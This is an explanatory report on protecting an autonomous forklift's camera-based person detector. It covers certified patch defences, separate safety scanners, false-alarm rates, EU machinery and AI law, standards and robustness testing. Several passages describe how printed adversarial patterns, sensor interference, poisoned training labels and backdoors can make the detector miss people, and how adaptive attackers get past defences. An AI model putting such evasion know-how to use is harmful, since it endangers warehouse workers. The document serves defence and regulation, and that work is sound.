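With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, the guarantee then holds if an attacker changes all 519,168 values by 0.4/255 each, or changes one value from black to white, but not if the attacker changes two values that much. A printed patch changes thousands of values by large amounts, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. By the rule of three, establishing that p is at least 0.99 takes about 300 noisy copies for which the network always gives the same answer. At ten frames a second, the network would have to run about 3,000 times a second.

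*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence with a guarantee against adversarial patches. The software covers part of the picture with a blank square, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the square in other positions. At least one position must hide the whole patch. If all the answers agree, they are correct, provided the classifier is right whenever the patch is hidden.

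If the answers disagree, the software takes each minority answer, keeps the square that produced it, and tries a second square in every position. If the first square hides the patch, all the new answers agree and the software accepts the minority answer. If the first square doesn't hide the patch, one of the second squares will hide it and change the answer, so the software rejects the minority answer. If it rejects every minority answer, it returns the majority answer. This procedure is always right if the classifier would recognise the unattacked picture with any two squares on it.

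*PatchCURE* (2023) gives the formula for the size of the squares. To hide any patch of width p when the square moves in steps of s pixels, its width must be at least

m = p + s − 1

In a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area. With steps of 33 pixels, the squares must be 64 pixels wide, and six positions fit along each side, which gives 36 positions and 630 pairs of different positions. Checking whether the guarantee holds for one picture therefore takes 666 runs of the classifier. In normal operation, a picture needs only the first 36 runs if they all give the same answer.

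PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, against a patch covering 2% of the picture. That is, it classifies 62.1% of the test pictures correctly, and no such patch could change those answers. Its accuracy on pictures without a patch is 83.9%. Later papers such as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) and *CertMask* (2025) still treat it as the leading method to improve on.

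The result may not hold for other pictures. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original method could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures with two classifiers, because the classifiers often misread signs with a blank square on them. Training the classifiers on such pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. To get a similar guarantee, the forklift's manufacturer would have to train and test on warehouse pictures.

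**ObjectSeeker.** A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, but a forklift's detector must find every person in it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the picture with evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines. For each line, the software runs the detector on each side separately, with the other side blanked out. If a line passes beside the patch and leaves enough of the person on the other side, the attacker can't influence what the detector finds there. The software adds the people found this way to those found in the full picture. The method guarantees that a rectangle will cover at least part of the person, which is enough to stop the forklift.

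With k lines in each direction, this takes 4k + 1 runs per frame. Zheng and colleagues used 30 lines, so the forklift would need 121 runs per frame, or 1,210 per second. Xiang and colleagues report that ordinary performance fell by only about one percentage point. They also certified two to six times as many objects as the only earlier method, which certified about 10% to 30% of objects even when the patch was small and far from the object.

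In the 2025 comparison, ObjectSeeker did worse against an actual patch than the best defences without a guarantee. Average precision on YOLOv3 was 69.16% with ObjectSeeker, 87.42% with NutNet and 32.20% with no defence. Which defence is better depends on the attacker, because NutNet does better against patches like those already published, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee still holds against an attacker who has studied the defence.

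The guarantee covers only one patch, however, and quickly becomes harder to provide for more. It doesn't help against a jacket and trousers covered in the pattern, because every half-picture that contains the person also contains the pattern. It also applies only to the labelled test pictures, so a certified share of 60% guarantees nothing for a worker in a pose that wasn't in the test.

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, noted that adaptive attackers could get past any single published defence of this kind. It concluded that developers must combine several measures at different levels, with defences inside the model as the last line. It also said developers should assume that the attacker knows which defence they use. Better defences have appeared since 2020, but the recent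 tests give no reason to revise that conclusion.

### When the detector fails anyway

For the forklift, the most effective measure is a separate safety channel without machine learning, such as a laser scanner that triggers the brake itself. It still works if printed patterns, backdoors or changed thresholds defeat the camera system, so an attacker would have to target the scanner.

The scanner only has to monitor the area just ahead of the truck. With the speed and brake assumed earlier, the truck needs 1.4 metres to stop, so the scanner could stop it for anything within, say, 1.7 metres, while the camera slows it for people further away. If an attacker fools the camera, the truck brakes late and hard instead of hitting someone. Someone who steps out from behind a rack less than 1.4 metres ahead is still in danger, whichever device detects them.

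The camera must be able to trigger a stop but never cancel one. Letting it suppress the scanner's response to pallets would avoid many needless stops, but a pattern that makes the detector classify a worker as a pallet would then suppress the scanner's response to the worker as well.

**Diverse sensors and models.** A thermal camera doesn't detect colours printed on cloth, and a radar doesn't depend on colour or heat. If any one sensor can stop the truck, an attacker has to defeat all of them. Berghoff and colleagues also suggest running several models, ideally of different designs and trained on different data, because adversarial examples often transfer between similar models. They offer this as an intuition rather than a tested result.

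They mention a majority vote as a way to combine the models, but for the forklift this could be worse than having a single model. Suppose an attack makes each of three detectors miss a person with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority vote fails if at least two of them miss the person:

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ ≈ 0.78

If one detection is enough to stop the forklift, the system fails only when all three models miss, with probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34. Berghoff and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, under which the system raises an alarm or enters a safe state whenever the models disagree. This rule is better for the forklift, though it causes more needless stops.

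**Plausibility checks over time** use the fact that people don't suddenly disappear. If the detector reports somebody 8 metres ahead and then loses them, the truck can slow down and stay slow until it has passed the place or the person has clearly left. The truck takes 38 frames as it approaches from 9 metres to 1.4 metres. A pattern that hides a person in each frame with a probability of 70%, independently of the other frames, would hide the person in all 38 with a probability of about one in a million. At 96% per frame, the probability is 21%. The check therefore works well against brief interference and imperfect patterns, but poorly against a pattern or backdoor that works from the first frame to the last.

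Software can also check whether a detection is physically plausible. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) found that when patches were placed in the background to create false objects, the resulting bounding boxes were no larger than the patch, so an implausible size can reveal a false object. But a truck that ignores "people" who are too small may also ignore a crouching worker. The truck should slow down for a doubtful detection instead of discarding it.

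A speed limit reduces the harm from every attack, including unknown ones, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. A loaded 3-tonne truck has 6,000 joules at 2 metres per second but 375 joules at 0.5 metres per second, and at the lower speed it stops within about 16 centimetres. It can still crush a person against a rack. A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms has only 1.25 joules at that speed, so an arm that limits its own force may touch someone without injuring them. The speed limit has to be out of the attacker's reach, for instance in a separate drive controller and not in the software that runs the detector.

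When a check fails, the machine needs to enter a safe state, a condition in which it can't hurt anyone. For the forklift, this would be a controlled stop without dropping the load, and a person would have to confirm the restart. A safe state protects against a blinded camera, a cut cable or an altered file. It can't protect against a convincing false image of an empty aisle, because no check fails and nothing triggers the stop.

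### Protecting the software and the site

A digital signature protects the model's weights after they leave the manufacturer. The manufacturer calculates a short number from the file and signs it with a secret key, and the truck verifies the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the weights, verification fails and the truck rejects the file. The truck must also reject old versions, because a release from two years ago has a valid signature but may miss more people than the current one.

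Secure boot applies the same idea whenever the truck starts. Unchangeable code in the processor verifies the first program, which verifies the next, and so on up to the detector. Neither measure helps if the manufacturer has signed a model that contains a backdoor or an attacker has stolen the secret key. A truck that runs for weeks without restarting also needs checks during operation.

The confidence threshold and monitored zone need protection too, but the warehouse may have good reasons to adjust them. The signed software could set fixed limits, for example a threshold of no more than 0.5 and a zone of at least 1.7 metres. Then neither an intruder with the service password nor a shift leader who wants fewer interruptions could switch off the protection, though the intruder could still cause needless stops.

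An authenticated link between the camera and the computer prevents someone from inserting a different video. The camera calculates a code for each frame from the image, a secret key and a frame counter, and attaches it to the frame. Without the counter, an attacker could replay an old recording of the empty aisle with its codes intact. But the camera will also authenticate an image of a person wearing an adversarial patch, or an image already distorted by light or electromagnetic interference.

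Network separation, which IEC 62443 also covers, keeps the truck's safety computer out of reach of the office network and the internet, so an extortion group that breaks into the office network can't easily reach the brake. In Booz Allen's tests, such barriers slowed the AI models but didn't stop them. A service laptop that connects to both networks can also carry malicious software across.

Physical access matters at least as much. A lock on the service port stops casual changes, and a sturdy mount makes the camera harder to tilt. These measures don't keep a poster out of the aisle, but people can. Berghoff and colleagues point out that a person who supervises several automated border-control gates may notice an attack that fools the machine. Warehouse staff could learn to report unfamiliar patterns on walls and clothing.

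Logging can show who raised the threshold and when, although it blocks nothing by itself. The truck should send the log to another computer so that an intruder can't simply delete it. Berghoff and colleagues also want developers to record the training, including the data, settings and starting values of the random-number generators, so that others can reproduce the results and trace problems.

Data provenance, a record of where each training picture came from and who labelled it, makes poisoning harder to hide. Checking random samples of the labels helps too. In the umbrella experiment, the attackers removed labels from 1.5% of the pictures. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one of these is

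1 − 0.985³⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

and an inspector could easily spot a person without a rectangle. The same check would do little against the attack hidden in the shrinking software. It altered only 0.14% of the pictures, so a sample of 300 would contain one about a third of the time, and the inspector would see nothing wrong at full size. Some programs look for suspicious training pictures by examining how the trained network represents them internally, but Berghoff and colleagues warn that these offer no formal guarantee and that an adaptive attacker may get around them.

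### What false alarms cost

Suppose the manufacturer adds a patch detector that stops the forklift whenever it finds a suspicious pattern, and it is wrong in only 0.01% of frames. At ten frames a second, the camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, so the truck makes

36,000 × 0.0001 = 3.6

needless stops an hour if every alarm stops it. This is about 29 in an eight-hour shift and more than 31,000 in a year of continuous operation. Real attacks would be so rare that almost every alarm would be false.

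The obvious remedy is to require three alarms in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, this would reduce needless stops to

36,000 × 0.0001³ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

an hour, or about one in 3,000 years. But a striped delivery box that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably do so in the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 3.6 false frames an hour then come in runs of ten on average, or 0.36 runs an hour, and 81% of these runs last at least three frames. The three-alarm rule reduces needless stops only from 0.36 to 0.29 an hour. It gets rid of isolated errors, which may not be the main problem.

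The rule also delays the alarm by two frames, or 0.2 seconds, in which the truck travels 40 centimetres. More importantly, the attacker no longer has to avoid detection completely. Suppose an adaptive patch triggers the alarm in 30% of frames, independently. Over the 38 frames of the truck's approach, at least one alarm is practically certain, but the chance of three in a row is only about 52%, so the patch would get past the stricter rule almost half the time.

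A graded response avoids most of this conflict. A single alarm could slow the truck to 0.5 metres per second for a few seconds, and three in a row could stop it. A false alarm then delays the truck by seconds instead of interrupting its work. If an attack triggers only an occasional alarm, the truck still slows down and can stop within a short distance. Someone could still slow the whole warehouse by hanging up a pattern that sets off the alarm.

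The table matches the measures to the attacks. The entries assume that the truck has each measure on its own.

| Measure | Printed pattern or clothing | False signals at the sensor | Backdoor or poisoned data | Changed weights, settings or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Fewer misses, no guarantee | Little help | Little help | No help |
| Patch detection and removal | Good against familiar patches, often weak against adaptive ones | Little help | Little help | No help |
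| Certified masking (ObjectSeeker) | Guarantee for one limited patch, in some pictures | No guarantee | No guarantee | No help |
| Separate scanner that can stop the truck | Blocks it | Blocks attacks on the camera, not on the scanner | Blocks it | Blocks it if the scanner has its own access controls |
| Diverse sensors, any of which can stop the truck | Blocks patterns that fool only one sensor | Blocks attacks on a single sensor | Helps if the models have different origins | Helps if one password doesn't open all of them |
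| Plausibility checks over time | Help if the detector finds the person in some frames | Help against brief interference | Little help | May reveal replayed video |
| Speed and force limits | Less severe injuries | Less severe injuries | Less severe injuries | Less severe injuries, unless the attacker can change the limits |
| Signed files and secure boot | No help | No help | Only against changes made after signing | Block altered weights and software |
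| Authenticated camera link | No help | No help | No help | Blocks inserted and replayed video |
| Network separation | No help | No help | Protects training computers if it covers them | Blocks many remote intruders |
| Locks and attentive staff | May keep patterns out of the aisle | May reveal equipment near the truck | No help | Hinder changes made at the truck |
| Data records and label checks | No help | No help | Reveal missing labels, not hidden changes | No help |
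| Logging | Helps to investigate afterwards | Helps to investigate afterwards | Helps to trace the source | Reveals changed settings if the log is out of reach |

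## What do the law and the technical standards require?

The forklift's manufacturer will soon have a legal duty to consider attackers when it sells in the European Union. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which still applies, requires control systems to withstand external influences but doesn't mention malicious ones. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, explicitly includes malicious influences and will replace the directive on 20 January 2027. Dealers may continue to sell trucks that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before that date.

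The preamble to the adopted text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) explains that earlier product law had gaps in covering AI and connected devices, and that malicious third parties can make a machine unsafe. Manufacturers must therefore take proportionate measures, but only to protect safety. The Regulation covers an attack that raises the detector's confidence threshold, for example, but not one that only reads delivery schedules from the forklift's computer.

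### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, which a machine must meet before anyone may sell it. Section 1.1.9, "protection against corruption", deals with connections, software and data. For the forklift, it means roughly the following:

- Plugging a laptop into the service port, or connecting to the truck remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
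- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on, such as the weights, the threshold and the monitored zone, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Hardware that gives access to this software needs the same protection.
- The truck must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running.
- The truck must collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, whether or not the change was legitimate.

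Section 1.2.1, on the safety and reliability of control systems, requires them to withstand operating stresses and external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The truck must also keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload, so that an authority can check them.

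These rules deal well with the person most likely to tamper with the detector, a shift leader who raises its threshold to avoid needless stops. Section 1.2.1 forbids the change, section 1.1.9 requires a record of it, and under section 1.4.1 protective devices must not be easy to bypass. The same rules apply to on-site retraining that teaches the detector to ignore workers in a certain jacket.

The rules require "adequate" protection "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", but set no security level or maximum attack success rate.

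### Does a printed pattern count as corruption?

Section 1.1.9 is a poor fit for a poster in the aisle, because the poster leaves the truck's software, settings and hardware unchanged. The section's other duties also make little sense here, since there is no intervention in the software to record. The best argument for applying the section is that camera images are data on which safety depends, so a pattern designed to mislead the detector corrupts them. But an accurate picture of a misleading object isn't corrupted in any ordinary sense.

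Section 1.2.1 fits much better. A pattern in front of the camera is an external influence, and safety engineers normally count a sensor and the software that interprets it as part of the control system. The wording does not require the attacker to touch the machine, so a third party who puts the pattern there to keep the truck from stopping is making a malicious attempt leading to a hazardous situation.

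By 2027 the manufacturer will find it hard to argue that the attack wasn't "reasonably foreseeable", because researchers have been publishing patterns that hide people from perception models since 2019, some of them with code. It might point out that most attackers would choose an easier method, but an attack can be foreseeable without being likely. The duty depends on the circumstances, so the manufacturer could more easily argue that the truck needs no special protection because the warehouse is locked and everyone in it is known.

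Another sentence in section 1.2.1 applies regardless of intent. Manufacturers must pay particular attention to ensuring that protective devices either "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A fooled detector does neither, but read literally, the requirement would also rule out ordinary misses, which no learned detector can avoid. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, however, Annex III requires the manufacturer only to get as close to it as possible. For the forklift, a separate scanner that can trigger the brake is well within the state of the art, so a manufacturer that relied on the camera alone would have to explain why it left the scanner out.

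The table extends this reading to the other attacks. The reading is an interpretation of the text, and no court has tested it because the Regulation doesn't apply yet.

| Attack | Section 1.1.9 (corruption) | Section 1.2.1 (control systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern or clothing | Probably not | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable |
| False light, echoes or interference at the sensor | Perhaps, because the sensor's data are false | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable |
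| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Unclear, because the tampering happened before the truck existed | Probably, as a malicious attempt or an error in the control logic |
| Changed weights, threshold or monitored zone | Yes | Yes |

Section 1.5.11, which requires that external radiation not interfere with the machine's operation, is also relevant to attacks on the sensor. It may have been meant for accidental interference, but its wording makes no exception for a laser aimed on purpose.

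### When must an outside body check the detector?

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. Products in Part A always need a notified body, an independent organisation that examines the design or the manufacturer's quality system. Products in Part B need one only if the manufacturer hasn't followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

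Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but it is disputed whether one that the manufacturer trains and freezes before delivery also does.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, under which a frozen model doesn't count because its behaviour no longer evolves. Other passages also support this reading. The preamble describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions, and the risk assessment must cover hazards that arise from an intended evolution of behaviour over the machine's life. The drafting history supports it too, since the European Commission's 2021 proposal listed safety software "including AI systems", and the Parliament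 and the Council replaced this with the present phrase.

The purpose of the list supports the broad reading. A product can be put in Part A because it is unclear how to assess the risks of a new technology, and freezing a network does little to remove that uncertainty. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a frozen model can also be hard to verify. Section 1.2.1 already prohibits a machine from changing its own settings where this could create a hazard. A person detector that kept learning could hardly comply, so the narrow reading would leave the category nearly empty.

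The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail, because courts start from the text. Some cases fall awkwardly in between, though. Suppose the manufacturer collects pictures from its trucks, retrains the detector every month and sends out new weights. Each version is frozen, but the detector in the warehouse still changes with each update, partly in response to pictures taken there.

For a frozen detector, the outcome also depends on how it reaches the customer, because the Regulation uses "safety component" only for products sold independently:

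| Detector | If a frozen model doesn't count as self-evolving | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, sold separately as a device that detects people | Part B: notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything | Part A: notified body always |
| Frozen, built into the forklift by its manufacturer | Not listed: the manufacturer assesses it alone | Part A: notified body, for that system only |
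| Still learning in the warehouse | Part A: notified body always | Part A: notified body always |

The middle row is odd because the same camera may need an outside examination if a supplier sells it to many truck makers, but would not need one if a truck maker designed it itself.

A group of experts is writing a guide to the Regulation that includes a part on AI. The European Commission confirmed in its draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) that the guide won't be binding. According to the minutes, certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the certified products must meet any new requirements that apply to them. If that requires a notified body, the body can limit its examination to cybersecurity, AI safety or both.

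### What the AI Act demands, and why it no longer applies directly

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more explicit about deceptive inputs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack specific to AI:

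- manipulation of the training data
- manipulation of pretrained components
- inputs designed to make the model err, which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting information from the model

This covers the poster in the aisle however "corruption" is interpreted. It also covers the poisoned labels and the downloaded weights.

The forklift's manufacturer was due to comply with Article 15 as well as the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists other product laws. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws. For products covered by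 Section B laws, only a handful of the Act's provisions apply, and the high-risk requirements have to be introduced through the product law itself.

To fill the gap, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are rules that the Parliament and the Council authorise it to make. These acts must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. As of early October 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published a draft.

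A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standard on AI yet. Until it does, a high-risk AI system in a machine will get the same presumption under machinery law if it follows the harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

The presumption helps less than it seems to, because it concerns the requirements in Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems", and most of those won't exist until the delegated acts apply. It also depends on the AI Act standards being ready, and the legislators gave the standards' late arrival as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

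### The trade unions' objection

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) set out its objection in an article for Social Europe. The article opens with a forklift driver whose AI-supported emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

ETUC argues that removing machinery from the AI Act was an avoidable risk because the Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork. The change replaced clear requirements with rules that nobody has seen. Standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave systems such as this brake outside the high-risk category. It wants the Commission to act well before 2028.

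Legislators argue that two laws covering one machine might overlap, and that machinery is a specific enough sector to have its own rules. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, manufacturers in principle won't need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. ETUC says parts of the machinery industry lobbied for the change to simplify compliance and make European firms more competitive.

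The unions overstate the loss when they say the move has stripped workers of existing protection, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all the products concerned until 2 August 2028. If machinery had stayed in Section A, Article 15 would have begun to apply to it only on that day, which is also when the delegated acts are due. Section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. Those data might have explained the failure in the forklift story, but only if the system counts as self-evolving. Even then, the data are kept only to answer requests from a national authority, so the driver and the safety representative would have no right to see them.

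The unions have the stronger argument on duplication, and the Omnibus itself supports them. One recital gives the danger of overlaps as the reason to move machinery, but another states that the AI Act complements the product laws without duplicating them, because it covers AI-specific risks, including attacks by third parties.

The unions are also right about the uncertainty. Article 15 would have applied automatically in 2028, but the delegated acts will apply only if the Commission writes them in time. The acts' requirements must "reflect" the relevant parts of the AI Act, which leaves the Commission room to weaken them. The Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act within two months, or four if they extend the period, but they can't amend it. A good way to judge the result for the forklift will be to check whether the requirements still mention "adversarial examples" or an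 equivalent.

### A gap that depends on the word "high-risk"

Even a faithful delegated act might not cover the forklift. The AI Act classifies an AI system in a product as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product has to undergo third-party conformity assessment. As the table above shows, a forklift with a frozen, built-in detector may not need assessment by a notified body. If it doesn't, its detector isn't high-risk, and the new requirements won't apply to it. The meaning of "self-evolving" would then determine both who checks the detector and whether the rules explicitly require protection against deceptive inputs.

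A separately sold detector is in a better position because it is on the Part B list. The Omnibus clarifies that a product can contain high-risk AI even if its manufacturer is allowed to rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body.

The definition of "safety component", at least in its present form, matters less than ETUC fears. Under the new wording, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people. AI used solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An emergency brake seems to meet both tests. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that under the Commission's draft guidelines, only the AI Act's definition counts for this classification. The Machinery Regulation's restriction of the term to products sold independently therefore doesn't apply here.

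### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers almost any product with software that can connect to a device or network, including machines. The manufacturer has to assess cybersecurity risks, deliver the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect its data and settings, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. These updates are the more important addition, because the Machinery Regulation mainly covers the truck's condition when it goes on sale.

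The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act apply side by side, and the manufacturer can draw up a single declaration of conformity for both. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can help show compliance with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate this. The Machinery Regulation does give machines certified under a European cybersecurity scheme a presumption of conformity with those two sections, though only as far as the certificate covers their requirements.

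High-risk AI systems under the AI Act that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for such systems should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Since machinery is now in Section B, the delegated acts will determine whether a similar rule applies there. If they copy the rule, much will depend on how seriously manufacturers take that sentence in the preamble, because an assessor could easily approve the truck's passwords and updates without considering attacks on what its camera sees.

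The act also requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Its definition of a vulnerability includes any susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit. A detector's weakness to a printed pattern might count, although the definition was probably written with software flaws in mind.

With the dates of the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted, the timetable is:

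| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 11 December 2027 | The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The delegated acts on high-risk AI in machinery must apply |

Manufacturers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on attackers almost eleven months before the broader cybersecurity law applies. Many position papers asked the European Commission to delay sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 so that they would apply from the same date as that law. At the expert group's meeting in April 2026, the Commission said that it foresaw no delay, and a manufacturers' representative suggested having a "Plan B".

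### What the standards cover

The most important standard for January 2027 is EN 50742, *Protection against corruption*, from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC. The public consultation ended in February 2026, and the standard has reached the final draft stage, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. CENELEC was aiming to publish it in October and hoped that the Commission would reference it in the Official Journal before January. If the reference comes late, no harmonised standard will cover the new cybersecurity requirements when they start to apply. A company that sells a person-detecting camera separately would then need a notified body, even if it had done everything else correctly.

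Older standards can't fill this gap. The Commission is reviewing around 670 of them for use under the new Regulation and will add restrictions to any that don't cover the new requirements, such as those on AI safety.

EN 50742 is unlikely to help with the poster. DIN's project entry describes its scope as software, data, and hardware that can transmit signals or data, where these could influence safety. A catalogue entry for the draft adds that it covers section 1.1.9 and the associated points of section 1.2.1 on malicious attempts and logging, but not the safety of control systems. Section 1.2.1 is the clause that best fits a printed pattern, but the draft apparently covers it only where it concerns corruption. The presumption of conformity applies only to what the standard covers, so a manufacturer could follow all of EN 50742 and still have to show separately that the truck withstands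 a misleading pattern.

The main parts of the IEC 62443 series have been in force for years. The series grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand, and covers secure development, access control, updates and network separation. It also requires components to validate the syntax, length and content of inputs that affect control, which comes close to addressing adversarial manipulation. But an image of a person in adversarial clothing would pass this check, because its format and size are correct and it shows a plausible scene.

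IEC TS 63074, a 2023 technical specification, connects IEC 62443 to machine safety. It explains how security threats and vulnerabilities can undermine a safety-related control system and helps a team decide which of them matter. It would be a good starting point for protecting the forklift's threshold and service port, but it has no specific method for learned models.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. These mostly concern unauthorised access. They would apply to a robot cell rather than the forklift, since driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

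Two other documents deal with deceptive inputs directly. ISO/IEC 27090, which had become a draft international standard by 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, including evasion, poisoning and model theft. It describes threats and possible countermeasures but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. The European AI cybersecurity standard, drafted as prEN 18282, is meant to support Article 15. The Commission requested that it include measures against manipulated training data and adversarial examples. Once it is finished and referenced, the interim presumption could make it the first harmonised standard on adversarial examples that counts under machinery law, though only for high-risk systems.

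| Document | Status | Scope | Deceptive inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50742 | Final draft, publication planned for October 2026 | Corruption of a machine's software, data and connected hardware | Apparently not |
| IEC 62443 | Published, several parts | Security of industrial control systems | Not specifically |
| IEC TS 63074 | Published 2023 | Security threats to safety-related control systems | Not specifically |
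| ISO 10218 | New edition 2025 | Industrial robots and robot cells | Not specifically |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft international standard in 2025 | Security threats to AI systems | Yes, as guidance |
| prEN 18282 | European draft | Cybersecurity of AI systems under the AI Act | Yes |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in functional safety, also covers such inputs but is only informative. The documents that machine builders already use therefore protect the truck's software. Those that address the camera's input come from AI specialists and contain little about brakes and stopping distances. None of these documents sets an attack success rate above which a detector is unacceptable.

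### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer doesn't need a general conformity assessment before selling a forklift, and federal workplace law puts the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. An employer might argue that an adversarial pattern isn't yet a recognised hazard in warehousing, though it would be harder to argue this about a disabled sensor. Voluntary standards supply much of the detail. The American robot standard R15.06, revised in 2025, adopts ISO 10218, and B56.5 covers driverless trucks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a detailed classification of attacks on machine learning, including evasion and poisoning. Nobody has to use it, but after an accident a court could still ask why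 the manufacturer ignored it.

In Great Britain, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 still follow the old EU directive, so they contain no counterpart to section 1.1.9 and no mention of malicious third parties. Employers have general duties to provide safe equipment. The government's 2025 code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI covers attacks such as data poisoning, but it is voluntary. Northern Ireland follows EU rules for goods, so the Machinery Regulation should apply there. A British manufacturer that sells the same forklift in Great Britain, Northern Ireland and the EU will probably build every unit to the EU rules.

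## How should resistance to attack be tested?

Neither the law nor the machinery standards set a maximum attack success rate, so the manufacturer and the assessor have to agree on a test programme themselves. A sensible programme has seven steps: define the attacker and the harm, review data and supplier records, attack the model digitally, attack the truck physically, try to break into its software, check its safe state, and retest after changes. This order saves money because digital attacks can expose a weak model before anyone rents a test hall.

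### Defining the attacker and the harm

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that such a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If the manufacturer says only that its detector "resists adversarial patches", a tester could cover a person from head to toe in a printed sheet and declare the claim false. The manufacturer could reply that it never meant patches that large.

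A usable threat model for printed patterns might be that the attacker knows the detector's design and weights but can't change them, can wear or put up printed material of up to one square metre, and wants the truck to hit someone in its path. Attacks on the sensor, the training data and the software each need a similar threat model. The classification by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, helps to find omissions. For example, it distinguishes attackers who can control the training data, the source code or the model from those who can only send the model inputs.

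Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A signing key can meet these conditions, but the detector's weights can't, because replacing them means retraining the detector and repeating the functional tests.

The harm should be defined as a movement of the truck, such as touching a person, and not as an event inside the detector. This first step determines what the tests will cover. Real attackers may not stay within those limits, so someone needs to be responsible for every attack that is excluded. For example, the site manager might be responsible for posters larger than one square metre.

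### Four measures

**Attack success rate** is the share of trials under the stated threat model in which the truck touches the dummy. Counting frames instead would give the same 50% to a pattern that hides the dummy in every other frame, which delays braking by a tenth of a second, and to one that hides it throughout half of the approaches, which causes a collision in each of those.

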